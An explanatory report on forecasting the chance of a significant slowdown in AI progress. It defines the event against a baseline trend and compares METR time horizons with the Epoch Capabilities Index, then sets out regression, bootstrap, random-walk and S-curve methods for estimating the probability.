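# Forecasting the Probability of Significant Slowdowns in AI Progress

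## What counts as a significant slowdown

Forecasting a slowdown in artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating the probability that AI systems will improve much less over a stated period than their recent trend implies. The trend has been steep. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks that take a human programmer about 30 seconds. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. Many forecasts extend this trend into the future, which is a separate task from estimating how likely it is to flatten and by how much.

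A forecast such as "a 30% chance that AI slows down by 2029" has no definite meaning until the forecaster specifies five things: the measure of capability, the past period used as the baseline, the length of the forecast period, how far progress must fall below the baseline, and the rule for deciding afterwards whether it did. Two people who expect exactly the same future can give very different probabilities if they define just one of these differently.

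The event itself fits in one line. Write C(t) for the capability of the frontier (the best model so far) at time t, T for the date of the forecast, H for the forecast period in years, and b for the baseline trend, which is the gain per year over the chosen past window. A significant slowdown happens if

C(T + H) − C(T) < k × b × H

where k is a fraction between 0 and 1. At k = 0.5 the event is a gain of less than half of what the trend implies. Nothing in theory singles out one half. A stricter forecaster might choose a quarter, and would then have to report a probability that is no higher, since every shortfall that passes the stricter test also passes the looser one. Causes play no part in the definition: a deliberate slowdown, in which companies or governments choose to reduce the pace, counts in the same way as a shortage of chips.

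### Two measures of capability

The best-known candidate for C is the time horizon used by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, for most tasks METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long they take. It then runs the AI on each task six times and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is shorter.

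A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which AI agents usually finish several times faster. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers, so the horizon does not cover every kind of two-hour job. Even within those fields, success varies between tasks of similar length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of about that length and always failed on another third.

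The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, draws on many more tests. A single benchmark, or standard test, can distinguish between models only for a short while, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining about 40 benchmarks in a statistical model that gives each AI model one number for capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. An AI model's predicted score on a benchmark rises along an S-curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how steeply the score rises. Fitting all the results together puts about 200 models on one scale, including models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

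The scale's units are set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so 20 points equals the field's progress over those fourteen months. In the scores Epoch AI used on September 1, 2026, the record was 162.5, held since June by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. An undated and possibly newer dashboard by Globaia puts the frontier at 174, but that figure is not comparable with Epoch's September scores. The two sets appear to come from different fits, since Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122 and Epoch gives it 126.

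For example, suppose the frontier is at 162.5 in June 2026 and the baseline is 14 points a year, Epoch's estimate for recent models. At that rate, the frontier would gain 28 points in two years. With k = 0.5, a significant slowdown has happened if it gains less than 14 points, which would leave it below 176.5 in June 2028.

Both measures track results. The inputs that produce those results are called drivers, and the most important is compute, the computation developers use to train models and run experiments, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) separate training compute, which goes into the model itself, from experimental compute, which goes into the search for better methods. That search produces algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same capability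 with less compute. Whitfill and colleagues treat algorithmic progress as a multiplier on training compute, so doubling the multiplier raises capability as much as doubling training compute. They estimate that the multiplier grows about 3.5-fold a year, while Ho and colleagues estimate about sixfold. Under either estimate, compute growth could falter without causing a significant slowdown if methods improved fast enough to compensate.

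A change of method also explains the shape of recent trends. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) cautions that several things changed within the same few months. Developers had models use more compute when answering, and they relied more on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward that follows the initial training on text.

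Gains made after a model's initial training show up on some measures and not on others. OpenAI has proposed tracking perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text once its initial training is done. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds little difference on OpenAI's graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The same two models are 27 points apart on the ECI. A forecaster using perplexity since 2023 would have recorded a near stall. Perplexity misses the improvements developers make after initial training, which were most of the improvements in those years.

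### Slower growth, stalls, late releases and slow adoption

People use the word "slowdown" for at least four outcomes, and only some of them satisfy the formula. Slower growth means that capability keeps rising, but at less than k times the old rate. A complete stall means a gain of about zero. Any stall that lasts the whole period is also a significant slowdown, but most of the slowdowns that forecasters consider plausible are far short of a stall, so evidence of continued progress does not rule them out.

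Whether a pause counts as a stall depends heavily on H. GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) points out, while no later model has led for much more than three months. In Epoch's September data the frontier went from 126.2 to 126.5 in that year, against the 6 points that the trend for models of that era implies. So a one-year forecast made on the day of GPT-4's release would have ended in a significant slowdown. A two-year forecast from the same day would not: by March 2025 OpenAI's o1 had taken the frontier to 142.7, a gain of 16.5 points where the same trend implies 12. (The trend is one that Epoch fitted afterwards, and GPT-4's own score is uncertain by several points either way, so the example is only a rough one.)

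A late release is harder to tell from slower growth, because outsiders see only the models that companies release. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three models from the assessment that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 but had not released. Anthropic had earlier estimated that its progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.7. METR's estimate was 1.9, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to the newer, unreleased models in METR's data. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still defend the view that the rate had not changed apart from a single jump.

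A widening gap between training and release makes progress look slower than it is. A constant gap doesn't distort a forecast, because it moves the whole curve to the right without changing its slope. Suppose companies start holding models back six months longer than they used to. Over three years, the public frontier would lose a sixth of its expected gain, well short of the threshold. Over one year, it would lose half and reach the threshold, even though the underlying pace hadn't changed.

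Slow adoption doesn't affect C, because the systems exist and can do the work even if firms are late to buy them or reorganize around them. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives figures on a related problem, how benchmark capability translates into work inside the AI companies themselves. On real tasks, models reach 80% success at lengths of around nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations of METR's measure from ECI scores give lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. These companies are not slow adopters, so the gap comes mostly from what the benchmarks measure. Readers who care mainly about economic effects may therefore want to base C on real work, and the probability of a slowdown in that C could differ a good deal from the probability for time horizon or the ECI.

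### Why the scale matters

Because time horizon grows by doubling, "half the gain" is ambiguous. With a doubling time of four months, close to the 131 days that METR (2026) measured for models since 2023, the time horizon doubles nine times in three years and grows 512-fold. If the doubling time lengthens to eight months, the time horizon doubles only 4.5 times and grows about 23-fold. That is half the expected gain on a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, but the time horizon itself is less than 5% of its expected length.

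If k = 0.5 were applied to the raw level instead, a drift in doubling time from 4 months to 4.6 would count as a significant slowdown, although nobody could detect so small a change with present measurements. This is because half of the expected gain in level is reached after about eight doublings rather than nine, and eight doublings in three years means a doubling time of 4.5 months. The logarithm of the time horizon is therefore the sensible choice for C, which makes b the number of doublings per year.

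The same shortfall can also be measured in years. If progress runs at a fraction k of the baseline rate, it takes H/k years to reach the level the trend would have reached in H years. At half speed, the 512-fold growth expected in three years takes six. Whitfill and colleagues report their results as delays of this kind. In one scenario, which they base on OpenAI's projections of its own spending and call primarily illustrative, AI reaches a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is longer for more distant milestones because more of the progress they require takes place in the slow years.

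The ECI needs no such conversion, because it already behaves like a logarithm of the time horizon. Naam notes that about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has measured. By that rule of thumb, 14 points a year means a doubling time of a little over four months, and 6 points a year means ten months.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that we cannot say AI progress has halved, because that requires a scale on which one unit is the same amount of improvement everywhere, as a degree is on a thermometer, and no measure of AI capability has this property. The objection is sound for "true" capability, but a forecast about a particular index can still be resolved, since anyone can check whether the ECI rose by 14 points or by 28. The probability applies only to that index, and extending it to AI progress in general requires a further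 argument.

### Why the baseline matters

Epoch AI fits one straight line to the successive record-holders among reasoning models and another to those among the models before them. The first line rises by about 14 ECI points a year from September 2024, and the second, which runs from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by about 6. If progress fell back to 6 points a year, that would be a significant slowdown relative to the recent trend, at 43% of its pace, but it would match the older trend.

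Other reasonable windows give different rates. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI split the data at April 2024, regardless of model type, and found about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 after. A single line from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 gives 11.2 points a year. The table applies k = 0.5 to each of these rates as an illustration.

| Baseline | ECI points a year | 6 points a year as a share of baseline | Significant slowdown? |
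|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier after April 2024 | 15 | 40% | Yes |
| Reasoning models, from September 2024 | 14 | 43% | Yes |
| GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, one line | 11.2 | 54% | No |
| Frontier before April 2024 | 8 | 75% | No |
| Non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 | 100% | No |

In METR's data, whether a slowdown counts as significant also depends on the baseline period. The doubling time is 196 days over 2019–2025, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. A return to a 196-day doubling time would be a significant slowdown measured against the pace since 2024, because progress would continue at 45% of that pace, but not against the pace since 2023, where the figure is 67%.

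The newest candidate for a baseline is also the least certain. METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the ECI, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic returned to its earlier rate, it would keep 53% of the new pace on the central estimate, 67% at the low end of the interval and 36% at the high end, so whether the drop would count as significant at k = 0.5 depends on the true speedup. When all developers' models are included, progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and a return to the old rate would fall well short of a significant slowdown. Infobae reports that METR also considers it possible that growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually low, which would make the earlier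 rate a poor guide to what is normal.

There is no single correct window for measuring the baseline pace of progress. A recent window reflects current methods but rests on few models, and if the recent pace was exceptional, it makes a slowdown more likely almost by definition. A longer window averages over methods that developers no longer use. A fair comparison of two forecasts depends on both stating their window, and on neither forecaster choosing it after seeing which one gives the more striking probability.

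### The rule for deciding

C(T + H) has to be measured at the end of the period, and the measurement is often imprecise. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is a spread of 3.7 doublings, or about fifteen months of progress at a four-month doubling time. A rule that uses the central estimate of 12 hours always gives an answer, but sometimes a wrong one. A rule that requires the whole interval to be below the threshold will leave many cases unresolved, and the forecaster must then specify how to treat them.

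The measures themselves also change. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The gap between them grew from 4.7 doublings to 5.9, although neither model had changed. METR revised its tasks again in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes far longer and more open-ended work, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The full title of the update, which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that they are getting harder to measure. A forecast that runs to 2029 should therefore state which version of the measure it uses, whether a later version may replace it,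 and whether the starting value would then change too.

The rule must also specify which models count. METR does not test every release and warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models, so a flat stretch on its chart can mean only that more capable models went untested. Epoch AI avoids some of this problem by preparing its data in several ways, using only models that set a record on release, only the main numbered releases of three large developers, or the best score available on each day. Its broad conclusions about past trends hold across all of these methods, but when a single forecast is close, the outcome could depend on which method is used.

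### Who needs the estimate

The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes how Wall Street studies METR's chart for signs that the boom is tapering off, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and chips in the hope that the curve keeps climbing. Policymakers and safety researchers look at the same curve because of the risks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that the rate of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase, and that people outside the companies find it hard to tell what the rate is.

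Both groups usually receive a date, such as the year in which AI is expected to handle month-long tasks, but they need the probability of a long delay, which a single expected date doesn't show. With the two dates from Whitfill and colleagues and invented weights, a forecaster who gives 75% to 2029 and 25% to 2033 has an expected date of 2030, the same as a forecaster who is certain of 2030. Only the first forecaster sees a 25% chance of a four-year delay, which is long enough to ruin a lender to data centers or to give a regulator time to write rules.

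## Extrapolating the capability trend with regression and the bootstrap

The most direct way to estimate the probability of a slowdown uses only past capability scores and their dates. A forecaster fits a trend, extends it to the end of the forecast period, simulates how far actual progress might deviate from it, and calculates the share of simulated futures that end below the threshold. The estimate depends mostly on how the forecaster models those deviations.

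### From release dates to a fitted line

Four of the time horizons that Lee lists are enough to show the arithmetic. The forecaster takes the base-2 logarithm of each one, which turns 4 minutes into 2 doublings above one minute and 12 hours into 9.5. Ordinary least squares regression then finds the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line.

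| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doublings above one minute | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 9.5 | 8.9 |

The slope is about 2.5 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 4.8 months. Three more years at that rate would add 7.4 doublings, so with k = 0.5 a significant slowdown means fewer than 3.7 doublings in that time. This is only an illustration, because four points are far too few for a real forecast.

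*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) ran the same regression on METR's original results for 12 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019, with a time horizon of 2 seconds, to o3 in 2025, with 110 minutes. The doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% time horizon was four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 days.

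METR's later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. Its January 2026 revision puts it at 131 days for models since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, the exponential trend continues on tasks a computer can check, but models do worse on work that takes judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. So a forecaster who extends METR's trend is forecasting progress on tasks a computer can check.

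The regression also treats every doubling of the time horizon as an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dispute this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

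According to Lee's figures, the frontier crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 and o1. Some of the growth in any window that starts in 2023 may therefore come from the scale, and the same improvement in the underlying systems would produce fewer doublings later. That would make a slowdown in time horizon more likely even if AI kept improving at the same rate. There is no sign of such a slowdown yet. The frontier went from about 2 hours in April 2025 to 12 hours in February 2026, faster than the long-run trend.

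### What the bootstrap resamples

Kwa and colleagues got their interval of 166 to 240 days from a bootstrap, a way of estimating uncertainty by resampling the data many times and refitting the model to each sample. They resampled at three levels. First they drew families of related tasks at random with replacement, so that some families appeared twice and others not at all. Within those families they drew tasks, and for each task they drew individual attempts by the AI. For every resampled set they estimated each model's time horizon again from its logistic curve, which in symbols is

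probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where h is the model's time horizon, t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function. Then they refitted the line through the new horizons. After 10,000 rounds they had 10,000 doubling times, and the middle 95% of those made the interval.

The bootstrap shows how much the result would have varied if METR had picked other tasks of the same kind. It also shows why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single model's horizon. Tasks that take people the same time differ widely in difficulty for AIs, so a sample with many easy tasks raises every model's estimated horizon. This moves the whole line up but leaves its slope nearly unchanged.

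*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) finds the same pattern for errors in the human task times. METR treats these times as exact, although some tasks have few successful human attempts and some have none. It has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relies on estimates for the rest. When ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the confidence intervals of individual horizons widened by 14%. A systematic error in human times as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would bias the slope, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

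Suppose a forecaster in 2025 had used this bootstrap to estimate the chance of a significant slowdown, meaning fewer than 2.6 doublings in three years. One doubling every 207 days gives 5.3 doublings over that period, and even the slow end of the interval, 240 days, gives 4.6. If the errors in the slope follow a normal distribution, the chance of a slope low enough to count as a significant slowdown is less than one in a million.

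That figure is useless as a forecast, because the interval describes how fast time horizon grew between 2019 and 2025. The bootstrap resamples only past data, so every simulated future continues at a plausible estimate of the past rate. Kwa and colleagues projected a time horizon of one month (167 working hours) around mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. To see what drove the spread, they perturbed the tasks, the attempts, the choice of models, the human completion times and the statistical settings, 10,000 times each. They acknowledge that this analysis leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, and that these account for most of their uncertainty.

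### Measurement, slope and future departures

Measurement error is largest for the newest models, which are also the starting point of any forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a blog post from March 2026, describes an earlier forecast of the time horizon at the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, was 5 to 66 hours. That interval contains the forecast's entire range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so nobody could tell at the time whether AI had already reached the level forecast for December.

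Error in the slope matters more the further ahead the forecast reaches. For a line fitted to n points with scatter σ around it, the variance of the fitted line at a future date x is

σ² × (1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where xᵢ are the release dates and x̄ is their average. A prediction interval, which is meant to contain a future observation and not just the line, adds another σ² for that observation's own scatter. In the four-model example, the standard error of the line three years after the last point is 1.3 doublings, and the extra scatter raises it only to 1.5. Regression adds the same amount of scatter whether the forecast is for next month or for 2036. This follows from its assumption that progress always comes back to the same line, so that a bad year leaves no lasting mark.

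Progress departed from the trend line in the months after METR's first results. Starting from o3's time horizon of 121 minutes (METR's revised figure) in April 2025, a 207-day doubling time gives about 5.4 hours by February 2026, and the ends of the slope's confidence interval give 4.7 and 6.9 hours. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, well outside that range, although the measurement is so noisy that the old trend could still be right. Progress was faster than predicted, but the error is still evidence that the interval was too narrow, which matters when estimating the chance of a slowdown.

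The choice of fitting window can shift the forecast as much as all the uncertainty the bootstrap captures. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* was written when METR's estimated doubling time was seven months since 2019 and four months since 2024. It projects that AI will reach one-month tasks by the end of 2027 on the faster trend and by the end of 2029 on the slower one. That two-year gap is as wide as Kwa and colleagues' 80% interval. The post favors the faster trend but advises against extending either line much past one month of work, partly because AI would by then be automating much of AI research and partly because compute growth might slow around 2030.

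Some forecasters resample models instead of tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, drew a random sample of models 10,000 times, refitted the trend line each time, and recorded when the line crossed a workday, a workweek, a month and a year of human labor. The paper states that its bands reflect variation across the selected models but not the uncertainty in METR's tasks, and that the dates hold only if the trend continues. It also followed METR's rule of omitting models with a horizon above 16 hours, beyond which METR called its measurements unreliable on the task set it was then using. The rule is reasonable, but it removes only high values, mostly from recent models, which pulls down the late end of the line and could make steady progress look like a slowdown.

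Resampling models has a deeper problem because it treats them as independent draws, and successive record-setters are not independent. A new model usually inherits data, code and methods from the one before, often at the same company, and competitors copy what works. One discovery can improve several successive models, as happened when developers turned to reasoning models in late 2024. METR also tests the models on largely the same tasks, so their measurement errors are correlated. Finally, a model joins the list only if it beats the previous record, so an overestimate for one model raises the threshold for the next, and the series can never go down.

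METR's January 2026 trend rests on 11 record-setting models. If a few shared causes, such as research discoveries, account for most of the gains, these models contain much less information than 11 independent observations would. The bootstrap only resamples these models, so even thousands of resamples cannot simulate a year without such a discovery.

### The projection in the Rosetta Stone study

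Ho and colleagues applied the same kind of extrapolation to the capability scale behind the ECI. On their original scale, where GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4 scores 1.60, frontier models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending the line by three years, to October 2028, adds 1.65 units and takes the frontier to about 4.4. To make that number meaningful, they converted it into a time horizon with a formula fitted to the models METR had measured:

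time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × score − 4.58)

Their result is a time horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

A score of 4.4 in the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The published figure of 17 weeks appears to use 168-hour weeks. If so, it represents well over a year of human work.

If the frontier made half of the expected gain, it would reach about 3.5 units in October 2028, or a time horizon of about 64 hours. The low end of the projection's interval, 2.6 weeks, is longer than that on either definition of a week. If the projection is treated as a forecast, the chance of a significant slowdown would therefore be less than 2.5%.

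Ho and colleagues call the projection naive and caution that it does not account for the drivers of the trend. Slower growth in compute could slow progress, and AI systems that help with AI research could speed it up. They also backtested the method by fitting a line to the data available at the start of September 2024 and comparing it with the following year's results. The line slightly underestimated those results, and every model that advanced the frontier after that point was a reasoning model. They deliberately chose the date as the worst moment for the method, so the small error counts in its favor. However, this was only one test, covering a single year in which progress sped up.

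### A random walk with drift

A better forecast needs a model in which departures from the trend can last. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random amount. Each year starts where the last one ended, so the effect of a bad year lasts unless a good year happens to offset it.

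This changes how the uncertainty grows. Call the standard deviation of the yearly surprises s, and suppose the forecaster estimates the drift as the average change over the past m years. The variance of the forecast after t years is then

s² × (t + t²/m)

The first term, s²t, comes from new surprises, which add up year by year. The second comes from error in the estimated drift. This estimate is an average over m years, so its error has variance s²/m, and the forecast multiplies that error by t. The forecaster also estimates s from the same few years, so the errors follow Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which resembles the normal distribution but makes large misses more likely.

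Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, industrial chemicals and Japanese beer. For each technology and every possible past year, they estimated the drift from the five most recent yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs. The errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

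They traced the difference to surprises that carry over from one year to the next. A model in which 63% of each year's surprise carries over to the next fits the errors well, though the individual series, most of them short, suggest a weaker effect. With that adjustment, the spread of the errors matched a Student's t distribution. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at long range, but the difference was not statistically significant for forecasts of up to 11 years. Using more years of past data reduced the errors, up to 16 years, the most they could test well.

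The random walk also beat the straight-line regression on average, especially over short periods. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared this time-based forecast with one based on how much of a product the world had made so far. The production-based forecast was only slightly more accurate, and when one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction.

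The test is less reassuring about slowdowns because its sample favors technologies that kept improving. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They judged improvement on each technology's full record, including the years they went on to forecast, so a technology that improved for a while and then stalled for long enough would have been dropped. They report that their basic results do not depend on which data they leave out, and the 53 remaining series do contain breaks in trend, but someone in 2026 still does not know whether AI will keep improving.

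### A worked probability

As an invented example, suppose that time horizon has grown by 2 doublings a year for six years, with yearly deviations from that trend of s = 0.6 doublings. The trend implies 6 doublings over the next three years, and a significant slowdown means a gain of less than 3 in that period.

To simulate the three-year gain, the forecaster draws a drift from a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.6/√6, or 0.24, then uses that drift to draw three yearly gains and adds them up. The total is below 3 in about 90 of 10,000 runs. A formula gives the same answer without simulation. The variance of the total is 0.36 × (3 + 9/6) = 1.62, so its standard deviation is 1.27. A total below 3 is more than 2.4 standard deviations below the expected total of 6, which has a probability of 0.9%. The table shows how this probability changes with the assumptions.

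| Assumptions | Forecast error, in doublings | Probability of a significant slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.6, drift known exactly, normal | 1.04 | 0.2% |
| s = 0.6, drift estimated from six years, normal | 1.27 | 0.9% |
| The same, with Student's t | 1.27 | 3% |
| The same, with Student's t and 63% carry-over | 1.59 | 6% |
| s = 1.2, drift estimated from six years, normal | 2.55 | 12% |
| The same, with Student's t | 2.55 | 15% |

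(The row with carry-over uses an approximation that Farmer and Lafond warn is rough when there are so few years of data.)

A shorter record raises the estimated probability of a slowdown even when the measured pace is identical. With three years of data instead of six, and s still at 0.6, the probability under Student's t rises from 3% to 9%. This is a drawback of using a recent baseline, in addition to the chance that the recent pace was exceptional.

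The table also leaves out measurement error. If the estimates at the start and end of the period are both as noisy as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6, each has a standard error of about 0.9 doublings. Including both errors in the normal calculation for s = 0.6 raises the probability from 0.9% to about 5%. The additional slowdowns would be partly or wholly the result of measurement error. This calculation probably overstates the increase, because models tested on the same tasks share some errors, which cancel when the forecaster subtracts one score from the other.

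Most of the variation comes from s, which is hard to estimate from six years of data. If six yearly changes have a measured standard deviation of 0.6, a 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 0.4 to 1.5. So s = 1.2 is well within the interval, and other evidence suggests that the higher values are more likely. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically. The two curves they fitted to this relation give s values of about 0.9 and 1.5 at 2 doublings a year. With the normal distribution, those values give slowdown probabilities of 6% and 18%. Both values of s are extrapolations, because even the fastest-improving of the 53 technologies, DNA sequencing, improved by only about 1.2 doublings a year.

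AI's own progress has been even more uneven. In Epoch AI's scores from September 2026, the frontier gained 0.3 ECI points in the year after GPT-4's release, 16.2 in the next, and about 16 a year since then. At roughly five points per doubling, these are yearly gains of 0.1, 3.2 and 3.2 doublings, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Using that for s gives a probability of 22%. Three numbers are a very small sample, and counting from the day of GPT-4's release makes the first year's gain look as small as possible. Some of the unevenness also comes from release dates, which shift gains from one year to the next without changing the long-run path. I therefore treat 1.8 as a high estimate, but 0.6 looks too low given this history.

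Forecasters should also be wary of the random walk over long periods because it makes a large shortfall increasingly unlikely. With s = 0.6 and a normal distribution, the probability of falling short by half is 6% over one year, 0.9% over three and 0.06% over ten. This is because good and bad years increasingly cancel out, while the drift, whatever its true value, stays constant in the model. A lasting change in the drift would not cancel out, and a longer period leaves more time for one to happen.

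## Choosing between exponential, S-shaped and broken trends

A random walk with drift keeps the same drift forever, so a forecaster who thinks the pace could change permanently has to choose a curve that allows for it. An exponential grows at a constant rate, an S-curve flattens toward a ceiling, and a broken trend changes from one growth rate to another at some date. The choice among them can add more uncertainty to the forecast than any other source.

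*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits four curves to METR's task results. Each curve relates an AI's ability, roughly the logarithm of its time horizon, to its release date. The four curves predicted held-out results about equally well but give different forecasts.

| Curve for ability | Mean date of a one-month time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
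| Straight line (exponential time horizon) | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| S-curve | Almost never | None |

The first three curves reach one month within ten months of each other, so any of them would do for estimating the date. But all three give a very low probability of a slowdown, while the S-curve gives a high one.

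### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

The standard S-curve is the logistic function. For a time horizon h at date t, it is

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point, the date when the time horizon gains the most hours per year. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the formula reduces to L × e^(−rt₀) × e^(rt), which is an exponential. The ceiling and the inflection date appear there only as a single product. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later therefore leaves the early curve unchanged. At a doubling time of four months, a ceiling 1,000 times higher needs an inflection point only three years and four months later, and data from before the bend can't tell the two curves apart.

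The bend is also small when it starts. Two doubling times before the inflection point, the S-curve is 0.32 doublings below the exponential it started on, and at the inflection point it is exactly one doubling below. METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 covers 3.7 doublings. A change in the analysis can also be as large as the early bend. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a statistical correction that lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or 0.32 doublings, and those of earlier models by less.

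METR declines to fit S-curves because small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". Kwa and colleagues add that an exponential already explained at least 96% of the variance in their 12 models, so a curve with more parameters would probably overfit. They call the timing of any plateau essentially impossible to predict. These are good reasons to distrust a fitted ceiling, though a ceiling may still exist.

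An S-curve in time horizon is also a more drastic forecast than it looks. At the inflection point, the time horizon has reached half its ceiling, so it can double only once more. A forecaster who puts the inflection point in the past has in effect forecast a stall. Moss's S-curve is milder because it applies to ability, so half the doublings are still to come at its midpoint.

### A plateau fitted to METR's data

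*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve that minimized the average squared error in time horizon had its inflection point on June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper came out. According to Ge and colleagues, the inflection point of METR's own S-curve was far in the future.

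They also proposed an explanation for such a bend. In their second model, an AI's time horizon is a product:

h = γ₁ × base(t) × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning(t))

Here base(t) is the capability of the underlying language model, reasoning(t) is the capability added by training it to reason (zero for models without that training), and γ₁ and γ₂ set the scale. Each component follows its own S-curve. The fitted inflection point for base capability was November 21, 2024, about two months after the release of o1-preview, and the one for reasoning was June 6, 2026. On this account, larger models and more data drove the early exponential growth, and reasoning training kept the trend going as those gains shrank.

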